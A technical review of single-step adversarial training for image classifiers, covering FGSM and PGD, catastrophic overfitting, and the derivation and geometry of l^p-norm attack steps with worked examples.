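# Choosing the norm of a single-step attack in adversarial training

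## Single-step adversarial training and how it collapses

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. An image classifier, for example, learns from photographs that an attack algorithm has just altered to make it err, instead of from the originals. This works, but computing the alterations takes much more time than ordinary training, so researchers have looked for faster attacks. The fastest computes only one gradient per image. Training on such a single-step attack can produce a network almost as robust as training on slower attacks does, but it can also fail abruptly in the middle of a run, without any sign in the training loss. Whether it fails seems to depend partly on the norm the attack uses to measure the size of a change.

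### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed them to the near-linear behaviour of networks in high dimensions in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a linear unit has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, so it can be large for an image, which has thousands of inputs, even when ε is small.

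To define "slightly", we fix a norm and a radius ε, and allow every perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. The two main norms in the literature are the l2 norm, which is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute entry. Suppose an image has two pixels, and a perturbation brightens the first by 3/255 of the pixel range and darkens the second by 4/255. Its l2 norm is 5/255 and its l-infinity norm is 4/255, so with a radius of 4/255 the l-infinity bound allows this perturbation but the l2 bound does not. In this two-pixel case, the l2 bound is a disc and the l-infinity bound is the square around it, whose corners are √2 times as far from the center as the disc's edge.

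In higher dimensions the corners stick out further. For an input with d coordinates, a corner of the l-infinity cube is √d times as far from the centre as the nearest face. CIFAR-10, the benchmark behind most of the results below, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so d = 3,072 and the ratio is about 55.

The unit of 1/255 comes from 8-bit images, which cannot record a smaller change. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to motivate the l-infinity bound, arguing that a classifier should not change its output when every pixel changes by less than the sensor's precision. The usual l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is larger than that precision.

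### Training against an attack: PGD and FGSM

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it still has, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the results of training depend on how the attack approximates it.

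Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum loss with projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an l-infinity bound, the attack starts with a perturbation that is either zero or a random point in the cube, and computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. It then moves each coordinate of the perturbation by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips it to the interval from −ε to ε, and repeats. To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses, which suggested that an attacker relying on gradients would rarely do much better. The result doesn't rule out an isolated point with a far higher loss.

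Each step requires one gradient computation, so training against N steps takes roughly N times as long as standard training. Researchers also use the algorithm for testing, usually with more steps. PGD-50-10, for instance, means 50 steps from each of 10 random starts.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, computes only one gradient. It treats the loss as linear near x, so that L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the input gradient. Under an l-infinity bound, each coordinate contributes g_i·δ_i independently, so this approximate loss is largest when δ = ε·sign(g). If the gradient of the two-pixel image is (0.9, −0.1), FGSM returns (+ε, −ε). It changes both pixels by the same amount, although the loss is nine times less sensitive to the second. An l2 step of radius ε keeps the direction of the gradient and gives about (0.99ε, −0.11ε).

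Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on these examples, mixing clean and attacked images in equal parts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network's error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But this test used the same attack as the training. Stronger iterative attacks later defeated networks trained this way, and for several years most researchers thought single-step training could not protect against them.

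### The random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived single-step adversarial training with a small change. Their version draws δ uniformly from the cube, computes the gradient at x + δ instead of x, adds α·sign(g), and clips the result back into the cube. Each batch needs two backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about as much computation as two epochs of standard training.

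Single-step adversarial training produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, where earlier PGD training had taken some 80 hours. Much of the speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, which also speed up PGD training. With both changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes. Per epoch, the single-step method was about four times as fast.

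The failed runs were as informative as the successful ones. Wong and colleagues trained all the models below for ε = 8/255 with the same speed-ups and tested them with PGD-50-10.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
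| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Two of the networks have no robustness, which can't be detected from their clean accuracy. In the run with α = 16/255, the step is so long that, after clipping, the perturbation always ends at a corner of the cube, wherever it started. Wong and colleagues guessed that the perturbations need to be varied, because a network trained only on corners learns to resist only corners.

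Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested that guess and rejected it. They trained with ten-step PGD but forced every finished perturbation onto a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a network can train on corners alone without losing robust accuracy. They argue that the random start instead shortens the perturbation. With a random start, the recommended α = 10/255 gives a perturbation, after clipping, of about the same l2 length as plain FGSM with α = 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM at α = 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, and FGSM with the random start reached 45.60%.

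The random start does not always prevent collapse. In their experiments it raised the largest workable radius on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. Longer training can also lead to collapse despite the random start. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a random-start run at 8/255 that collapsed in epoch 91.

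### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been gaining robustness to multi-step attacks loses it, typically within about an epoch, while its accuracy against the single-step attack used in training stays high or rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, and measured it on test images throughout training. For more than twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The directions of the two attacks, which had been closely aligned, diverged at the same time.

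A collapsed network resists FGSM well but PGD not at all because FGSM tries only one point per image, and the network is right at that point and wrong at others nearby. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SORA* by varying the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a smaller change along the same line did more damage. PGD finds these nearby points because it moves in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Gui and colleagues found that most of the clean images the collapsed network misclassified became correct once FGSM had altered them, which they call label flipping. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore exceed clean accuracy, a pattern Teymourian and colleagues also report.

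By then the attack no longer works, so the network is training on perturbations that are harmless or even helpful to it, and most single-step methods do not recover.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, later examined the collapse at a finer scale by saving the weights of FGSM-trained networks every few dozen batches. At that resolution, the collapse took 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. About 16% of the previously robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median one, and these tended to be images that the network had classified by a narrow margin all along.

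Collapse requires neither a deep network nor a single-step attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, and some of their two-step PGD runs also collapsed at ε = 16/255. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, plain FGSM at 2/255 and 4/255 did not collapse. A large radius and a crude attack make collapse more likely, but researchers have not agreed on what causes it. Pan describes the weights drifting in directions that hardly change the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, in which the perturbation acts as a trigger.

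Robust overfitting is a second, milder problem, distinct from catastrophic overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training gradually reduces robustness on test images, even when the training attack is strong. In their PGD run on CIFAR-10, the error rate under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of 200 epochs. Robust overfitting shows up under the attack used in training, but only on images the network has not trained on, whereas catastrophic overfitting also shows up on the training images, but only under a stronger attack. A single-step run that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still suffer from robust overfitting.

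### Does the norm matter?

Nearly everything known about the collapse comes from l-infinity training. Experiments by Rice and colleagues gave an early sign that l2 training behaves differently. Over 200 epochs, random-start FGSM with the recommended step of 10/255 eventually collapsed, and they had to cut the step to 7/255. Single-step training under an l2 bound of 128/255 showed only the slow decline. Its error under attack rose from 29.2% at best to 31.6% at the end, compared with 28.4% and 31.1% for PGD training under the same bound, so the single-step error was less than one percentage point higher at both points.

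Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, started from this contrast. Using a larger network on CIFAR-10, they saw l-infinity training at 8/255 collapse while l2 training at 32/255 stayed stable. They attributed the difference to the direction of the step. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so when a few pixels carry most of the gradient, the step points well away from it. A step under a norm between l2 and l-infinity would follow the gradient more closely, which, on their account, should prevent the collapse.

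A weakness of the comparison is that the steps also differ in length. An FGSM step of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an l2 length of about 443/255, roughly fourteen times the l2 radius in Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison. In the runs of Rice and colleagues, the step that led to collapse was about three times as long as the stable one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown that shortening the step can prevent collapse without changing the norm. The l2 networks were stable, but Mehouachi and Jabari found that they had only limited robustness to l-infinity attacks. Crediting the norm itself would require showing that a lower order still helps when the steps are equally long.

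## Computing the step for a chosen norm

A single-step attack uses only one gradient, so the norm matters only through the formula that turns this gradient into a perturbation. One formula covers every order p, giving the l2 step at p = 2, FGSM as p goes to infinity, and a continuous range of steps in between.

### The best step on a linearized loss

Like FGSM, the general attack treats the loss as linear near the image. It needs the δ whose product with the input gradient, g·δ, is as large as possible while its l^p norm stays within ε. Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on this product:

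g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖g‖_q

Here q is the dual exponent of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. It equals 2 when p = 2 and 4/3 when p = 4, and it falls towards 1 as p grows.

Any allowed perturbation that reaches the ceiling is optimal. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, find it from the condition for equality. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the two sides are equal only if each δ_i has the same sign as g_i and |δ_i|^p is a fixed multiple of |g_i|^q. Taking the p-th root makes |δ_i| proportional to |g_i|^(q/p). Multiplying the definition of q by q shows that q/p = q − 1, so this is |g_i|^(q−1). Scaling the result to norm ε gives

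δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

Since p(q − 1) = q, raising each |δ_i| to the power p and summing gives ε^p · Σ|g_i|^q / ‖g‖_q^q, which equals ε^p. The step therefore has p-norm ε, the maximum allowed. It raises the linearized loss by exactly ε‖g‖_q.

At p = 2, the exponent q − 1 is 1, and the formula reduces to the normalized gradient scaled by ε, εg/‖g‖_2. As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0 and the step becomes FGSM, which changes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by ε. At p = 1, the whole budget can go to the coordinate where the gradient is largest in absolute value. Multiplying g by a positive number does not change the step.

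### How the exponent flattens the gradient

The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1), so the step for p = 4 takes the cube root of each gradient magnitude, and the step for p = 32 takes the 31st root. Taking roots brings the ratios between the magnitudes closer to 1. For example, if the gradient is g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1), the step for p = 2 divides g by ‖g‖_2 ≈ 4.58, which gives (0.87, 0.44, 0.22, 0.02) in units of ε. For p = 4, the cube roots of the entries are 1.587, 1.260, 1 and 0.464, and dividing them by ‖g‖_q^(q−1) ≈ 1.775 gives (0.89, 0.71, 0.56, 0.26).

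| Order p | Exponent q − 1 | Step, in units of ε | Largest entry / smallest | Rise in linearized loss | l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (0.87, 0.44, 0.22, 0.02) | 40 | 4.58ε | 1.00ε |
| 4 | 1/3 | (0.89, 0.71, 0.56, 0.26) | 3.4 | 5.59ε | 1.30ε |
| ∞ | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 7.10ε | 2.00ε |

The step's first coordinate changes little from row to row. Between p = 2 and p = infinity it grows by 15%, while the last coordinate grows 46-fold. Even so, the last coordinate contributes only 0.1ε to the final rise of 7.1ε.

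This also makes high orders sensitive to noise. Suppose a small error in the gradient turns the last entry from 0.1 into −0.1. The last entry of the step then changes by 0.04ε at p = 2, by 0.52ε at p = 4 and by 2ε at p = infinity. Mehouachi and Jabari compare the factor (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1) to a high-pass filter, because at high orders it is close to 1 except for entries very near zero. At p = 32, the step still moves a coordinate by 0.64ε even if its gradient is a millionth of ‖g‖_q.

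The last column of the table shows the difference in step length that complicates the comparison of l2 and l-infinity training, and this difference is much greater for real images. If all d entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the l^p step points in the same direction as the FGSM step and changes each pixel by ε·d^(−1/p). For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that is about 0.78ε at p = 32, 0.13ε at p = 4, and 0.018ε at p = 2. For any finite p, an l^p step of radius ε changes no pixel by more than ε, so it is also a valid l-infinity perturbation.

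One way to remove the difference in length is to enlarge the l2 radius. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that play Atari games and multiplied the l2 radius by √d, which makes the l2 step as long as the FGSM step. In the four-coordinate example this gives (1.75, 0.87, 0.44, 0.04), whose first entry exceeds the l-infinity bound. The l2 step can therefore match the FGSM step in l2 length or in largest entry, but not both, unless all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude.

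### Where the formula came from

Goodfellow and colleagues derived only the l-infinity case. They noted that the step is exact for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. On a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a radius of a quarter of the pixel range raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

The general formula appeared a year later. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived it with a Lagrange multiplier and wrote the exponent as 1/(p − 1). They then put the optimal step back into the training objective. To first order, training on l^p steps minimizes

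L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

The norm of the attack determines how training penalizes the gradient. Training with FGSM penalizes the gradient's l1 norm, which Lyu and colleagues considered unnatural because it treats some directions in input space differently from others. They preferred p = 2, which penalizes the gradient's Euclidean length, and used it in most of their experiments.

The 2016 attack DeepFool used the general formula without deriving it. Roth and colleagues note this and prove the formula from Hölder's inequality. Mehouachi and Jabari applied norms of intermediate order to the problem of catastrophic overfitting and called the resulting attack l^p-FGSM.

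### The single step as one iteration

The derivation so far assumes that the loss is linear in the input. For a smooth loss, FGSM and the normalized-gradient step fall short of the true maximum by order ε², according to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018). Halving a small ε therefore cuts the shortfall to roughly a quarter. For a given ε, the shortfall depends on how much the loss curves.

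Mehouachi and Jabari replace the straight surface with a convex one, which curves upward in every direction like a bowl. A convex function on a ball reaches its maximum on the boundary, so the best perturbation δ* can have norm exactly ε. At that point the gradient must be perpendicular to the surface of the ball, since otherwise sliding along the surface would increase the loss further. Writing this condition out gives the earlier formula with one difference, which is that the gradient comes from the perturbed image instead of the original:

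δ* = F_p(δ*), where F_p(δ)_i = ε · sign(h_i) · (|h_i| / ‖h‖_q)^(q−1) and h is the input gradient at x + δ

The unknown δ* appears on both sides of the equation, so δ* is a fixed point of F_p, meaning that F_p maps it to itself. The obvious way to look for it is to start from δ = 0 and apply F_p repeatedly. At δ = 0, h equals g, so the first iteration gives the single step. The second iteration computes the gradient at the attacked image and uses it to take a new step of norm ε from the original image. PGD instead adds a small step to its current perturbation.

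Roth and colleagues had earlier derived the same iteration from PGD for p = 2 and p = infinity. If the step size α grows without limit, the latest gradient step far outweighs the previous perturbation, so projecting back onto the ball leaves only a full step in the new direction.

For a single step, the convex and linear assumptions give the same perturbation, as Mehouachi and Jabari acknowledge. The fixed-point view doesn't change the attack, but it gives a way to estimate how far the single step is from the best one.

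### When the iteration converges

For p = 2, Mehouachi and Jabari answer this with one number:

K = 2ε · ‖H‖ / ‖g‖_2

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and ‖H‖ is its largest spectral norm in the ball, meaning the strongest curvature at any point in any direction. Dividing by the gradient's length makes K independent of the scale of the loss. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) introduced essentially the same ratio as "normalized curvature", a measure of a model's non-linearity that separates curvature from steepness.

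Moving by ε changes the gradient by at most ε‖H‖, which is K/2 times ‖g‖_2. The condition K < 1 therefore means that the gradient changes by less than half its original length anywhere in the ball. This is enough for convergence, by the following argument:

1. For two perturbations δ and δ′ in the ball, the gradients differ by at most ‖H‖ · ‖δ − δ′‖.
2. Each of the two gradients has length at least ‖g‖_2 · (1 − K/2), so neither is zero.
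3. For nonzero vectors a and b, the normalized vectors differ by at most 2‖a − b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖), a result known as the Dunkl–Williams inequality.
4. Together these give ‖F(δ) − F(δ′)‖ ≤ K/(2 − K) · ‖δ − δ′‖.

If K < 1, the factor K/(2 − K) is also below 1, so each application of F brings any two perturbations closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that F has exactly one fixed point and that the iteration converges to it from any starting point in the ball. The main text of the paper bounds only the distance between F(δ) and F(0), which is too weak for this conclusion. A later revision added the bound for any two perturbations.

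The same inequality bounds the error of the single step. The start δ = 0 lies at distance ε from δ*, so after one iteration the distance is at most K/(2 − K) · ε. The single step is therefore within ε/3 of the best perturbation when K = 0.5, and within ε/19 when K = 0.1.

The convexity assumption is unnecessary in this regime. A maximum inside the ball would require a zero gradient, which the second step of the argument excludes, so the maximum lies on the boundary. The condition K < 1 is also stricter than necessary. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the first l2 step is already the fixed point, however large K is.

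Mehouachi and Jabari draw a similar link to GradAlign, a training method from Andriushchenko and Flammarion that penalizes a network when nearby input gradients point in different directions. If the gradient points in the same direction before and after an l2 step, the iteration finishes after one step.

Orders above 2 are harder to handle because the step takes a root of each gradient entry's absolute value. At p = 4, when a gradient entry moves from −0.001 to 0.001 (with ‖g‖_q about 1), its entry in the step moves from −0.1ε to 0.1ε, a hundred times as far in units of ε. This ratio grows as the entry approaches zero, and no fixed constant bounds it. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore assume that every gradient entry has absolute value above some m > 0 for every perturbation on the boundary. This gives them a finite constant, but for orders above 2 it contains m^(q−3) and grows without limit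 as m shrinks.

This assumption is demanding because, on a smooth loss, a gradient entry that never comes near zero can't change sign. All 3,072 gradient signs of a CIFAR-10 image would therefore have to stay the same across the boundary of the ball. The bound also compares F_p(δ) only with F_p(0), so the proof for p > 2 lacks the comparison between arbitrary pairs of points that completes the proof for p = 2.

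### The small constant in the code

In the published algorithm, Mehouachi and Jabari add a small constant s to every |g_i| before computing the norm and the power, and leave sign(g_i) unchanged. They use s = 10^−12 in their ImageNet runs. The most obvious purpose of s is to avoid dividing by zero when an image's entire gradient rounds to zero.

Strictly, the constant doesn't make F_p Lipschitz, although they also say it does. Being Lipschitz would mean that small changes in the perturbation cannot cause disproportionately large changes in the step. But the sign still flips at zero, so the softened entry jumps there from −s^(q−1) to s^(q−1), up to the common scaling, whereas the original formula is steep but continuous. With s = 10^−12 and ‖g‖_q about 1, the jump is a negligible 0.0002ε at p = 4, but 0.82ε at p = 32.

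A larger constant changes the attack. With s = 0.1 in the four-coordinate example, the last entry of the p = 4 step rises from 0.26ε to 0.32ε. As s grows further, the entries approach equal magnitude and the step approaches ε·d^(−1/p)·sign(g), which has the same direction as the FGSM step. Whether s is large depends on the scale of the gradient. If the code averages the loss over a batch of 128 images, each image's gradient is 128 times smaller than it would be alone, so the same s is 128 times larger relative to the gradient.

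On CIFAR-10, Mehouachi and Jabari varied the constant and found a range of values that made training more stable without reducing accuracy. This fits poorly with their explanation of the collapse, because a larger constant turns the step away from the gradient at any finite order.

### How far the convexity assumption holds

Mehouachi and Jabari support the assumption with plots and an argument about the Hessian. They split the Hessian into a Gauss–Newton term, which is never negative in any direction, and a second term that multiplies the curvature of the network's outputs by the output errors. Training reduces the errors, so they expect the second term to shrink and leave a convex loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, however, the Gauss–Newton term shrinks too. In a two-class problem where the network gives the correct class probability s_y, both terms contain the factor 1 − s_y, so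 small errors alone don't make the Gauss–Newton term dominate.

A better reason comes from ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Within one linear region the outputs have no curvature, so the second term is zero and cross-entropy is convex. But the step usually leaves that region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM examples lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient jumps at the borders between regions. The Hessian inside the regions doesn't include these jumps, so a value of K computed from it can be too low.

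The plots show the loss around individual CIFAR-10 training images, along the directions of greatest and least curvature, after one and ten epochs of l^p-FGSM training. By the tenth epoch the surfaces are locally convex. This is direct evidence, but it covers only a few images and two directions around each.

Other experiments suggest that adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear, which suits a single step just as well. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports a large drop in curvature after adversarial training and finds that simple attacks then work almost as well as complex ones. Roth and colleagues measured how far the features of CIFAR-10 networks departed from their linear approximation. In networks trained on ten-step attacks, the approximation remained accurate up to the training radius, even in adversarial directions.

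All of this concerns networks whose training is going well. After a collapse, the single step is no longer a useful attack, and the loss is not convex along it. FGSM starts in a direction that increases the loss, and a convex loss would keep rising along the whole step. But in the collapsed network of Teymourian and colleagues, a shorter step was a more effective attack than the full one, so for many images the loss must fall again before the end of the step.

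## Measuring the angle between the step and the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to a wide angle between the training step and the input gradient. Researchers studying catastrophic overfitting also report two other angles, and "alignment" can refer to any of the three. All three are usually given as cosines. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their l2 lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

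### Three cosines

The step-gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between the single-step perturbation and the input gradient at the same image. Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined, compares the input gradient at the image x with the gradient at x + η, a random point in the l-infinity cube around x. The attack cosine is the cosine of the angle between the single-step perturbation and the perturbation PGD finds for the same image.

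| Cosine | Depends on | Extra cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Step-gradient cosine | The norm and the relative sizes of the gradient's entries | A few sums over the gradient |
| Gradient alignment | How much the gradient turns nearby | One more gradient |
| Attack cosine | How much the gradient turns along the attack, and the norms of both attacks | A PGD run, often ten gradients |

The step-gradient cosine of FGSM can be close to zero even when gradient alignment and the attack cosine are both 1. This happens in logistic regression if a few input coordinates account for most of the gradient. The gradient has the same direction everywhere, so gradient alignment is 1. PGD under an l-infinity bound ends at the corner of the cube that FGSM reaches in one step, so the attack cosine is also 1. Conversely, the step-gradient cosine can be 1 when gradient alignment is 0. Suppose the gradient is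 (1, 1) at a two-pixel image and (1, −1) at a nearby point. FGSM steps exactly along the gradient at both points, but the two gradients are perpendicular.

A wide angle between the step and the gradient therefore does not prove that FGSM is a poor attack. FGSM fails when the loss is curved, and only gradient alignment and the attack cosine respond to this curvature.

Gradient alignment takes less computation than the other measure, but it tests the loss in random directions. The random point is typically only 58% as far from the image as the FGSM example, and networks tend to be less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A high value can therefore overstate how linear the loss is along the FGSM step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a gradient alignment of 0.85 for a ResNet-18 before any training. For a network with one convolutional layer and random initial weights,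 they proved that the value is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches. They use this to explain why FGSM training works at first. Measuring gradient alignment takes one extra gradient, but using it as a training penalty takes more computation, because the optimizer must then differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights. In their experiments, the penalty made FGSM training about three times slower.

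The attack cosine is the most direct check on the single step, but it also takes the most compute. Pan tracked it every 50 batches and saw it decline for 200 to 300 batches before robustness to PGD fell. Both attacks should use the same norm, because an l2 step and an l-infinity step point in different directions, so the cosine can be low even on a perfectly linear loss.

### The angle of the FGSM step

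For FGSM the step-gradient cosine has a short formula. The inner product of g and sign(g) is the sum of the absolute values of g, which is its l1 norm. The vector sign(g) has length √d, so

cos = ‖g‖_1 / (√d · ‖g‖_2)

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) derives the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient for attacks that take repeated sign steps. The cosine is 1 if all d entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, and it approaches 1/√d as one entry dominates. On CIFAR-10 that lower limit is 0.018, an angle of 89°. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the sign step is 33.7° away from the gradient (0.5, 0.1).

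The factor √d applies only if no entry of the gradient is exactly zero. FGSM does not change a coordinate whose gradient is zero, so if only k entries are nonzero, √k replaces √d. For example, if the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has only one nonzero entry, FGSM changes only that coordinate and the angle is 0°. If the other entries are a trillionth as large as that one instead of zero, FGSM changes every coordinate by ε and the angle is 89°.

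A wide angle has to be weighed against the length of the step. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by

‖δ‖_2 · ‖g‖_2 · cos

The FGSM step has length ε√d, and its inner product with the gradient g is ε‖g‖_1, the maximum within the l-infinity cube. Cheng and colleagues call sign attacks biased and inefficient, but this is true only in comparison with gradient steps of the same l2 length, which usually fall outside the cube.

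Their own attack takes many small steps along the gradient, each as long as the sign step it replaces, and clips the result to the cube. They computed adversarial examples on one ImageNet network, Inception-v3, and tested them on another, Inception-v4. The success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 29.4% with sign steps to 41.9% with gradient steps, while both attacks always succeeded on Inception-v3. They also varied the step length. Clipping turned longer steps further from the gradient, and for most attacks an intermediate length transferred best. A better direction can therefore help at roughly equal length, but these experiments tested transfer between networks and involved no training.

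### Why the angle grows with the order

For a general order p, each entry of the step is proportional to |g_i|^(q−1) and has the sign of g_i. Putting this into the definition of the cosine gives

cos(p) = Σ|g_i|^q / ( ‖g‖_2 · √(Σ|g_i|^(2q−2)) )

For the four-coordinate gradient used earlier, g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1), the cosine is 1 at p = 2 (an angle of 0°), 0.938 at p = 4 (20.3°) and 0.774 at p = infinity (39.2°).

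Mehouachi and Jabari prove that, for orders of 2 and above, the angle never shrinks as p grows. The proof uses the function φ(r) = ln Σ|g_i|^r, and runs as follows:

1. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives ln cos(p) = φ(q) − ½φ(2q−2) − ½φ(2).
2. Its derivative with respect to q is φ′(q) − φ′(2q−2).
3. φ′(r) is a weighted average of the values ln|g_i|, with weights proportional to |g_i|^r. Increasing r moves weight towards the larger entries, so φ′ cannot decrease. (Its own derivative is a variance.)
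4. When q is at most 2, 2q−2 is at most q. The derivative in step 2 is then zero or positive, so the cosine rises with q and falls with p.

If all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the variance is zero and the angle is 0° at every order. For any other gradient without zero entries, the angle strictly increases with the order.

The result does not hold below p = 2, because q is then greater than 2 and the inequality in step 4 reverses. The angle increases again as p falls from 2. At p = 1, where the step changes only the largest coordinate, the cosine for g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1) is 0.873.

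The length of the step changes along with its angle. The l^p step raises the linearized loss by ε‖g‖_q, and this must equal its length times ‖g‖_2 times the cosine. Solving for the length gives

‖δ‖_2 = ε‖g‖_q / ( ‖g‖_2 · cos(p) )

When p increases, q decreases, so ‖g‖_q grows while the cosine stays the same or shrinks, and the step must get longer. Lowering p towards 2 at a fixed ε therefore always shortens the step, and also turns it towards the gradient unless the gradient's entries are equally large. This is a property of vectors and holds for any network, so comparing values of p at a fixed ε never isolates the effect of the angle.

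### Participation ratios

The FGSM angle depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the coordinates. Physicists have a measure for this, the participation ratio, which they use to describe how many sites an electron's wave function occupies:

PR = (Σg_i²)² / Σg_i⁴

If k entries are equally large and the rest are zero, PR equals k. Otherwise it gives an effective number of active coordinates, between 1 and d.

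Mehouachi and Jabari adapted it by bringing in the sign vector, which yields

PR1 = (g·sign(g))² / (g·g) = (‖g‖_1 / ‖g‖_2)²

PR1 also equals k for a vector with k equal nonzero entries and zeros elsewhere. In terms of PR1, the FGSM formula is cos = √(PR1/d), so the squared cosine is the fraction of coordinates that are effectively active. At an angle of 45°, PR1 is half the dimension. An FGSM step raises the linearized loss √PR1 times as much as an l2 step with the same ε.

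Only PR1 determines the FGSM angle, and PR can give quite a different count for the same gradient. PR depends on fourth powers, so large entries dominate it more, and it is never greater than PR1. For g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1), PR is 1.62 and PR1 is 2.40.

### The entropy gap

PR1 gives the angle at p = infinity, but not how quickly the angle closes as p comes down. That depends on a second quantity, the entropy gap. Let ρ_i = |g_i| / ‖g‖_1 be the share of coordinate i in the gradient's l1 norm. Mehouachi and Jabari define

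- H = −Σρ_i ln ρ_i, the Shannon entropy of the shares;
- H_m = −(1/d) Σ ln ρ_i, the plain average of −ln ρ_i over all coordinates;
- ΔH = H_m − H, the entropy gap.

H is at most ln d and H_m is at least ln d, so the gap is never negative. It is zero only when all shares are equal. For g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1), H is 1.02, H_m is 2.02 and the gap is 1.00.

The link to the angle comes from step 2 of the proof above. At p = infinity, where q = 1, the slope of ln cos is φ′(1) − φ′(0). The first term averages ln|g_i| using the shares ρ_i as weights, and the second averages it with equal weights. The difference between these averages is exactly ΔH. For q close to 1, therefore,

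cos(p) ≈ √(PR1/d) · (1 + (q−1)ΔH)

Mehouachi and Jabari obtained the same expansion from the numerator and denominator separately, and they solve it for q when they set the order for each training image. Its accuracy depends on how far p is from infinity:

| Order p | q − 1 | Exact cosine for g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1) | First-order expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 32 | 1/31 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
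| 8 | 1/7 | 0.866 | 0.885 |
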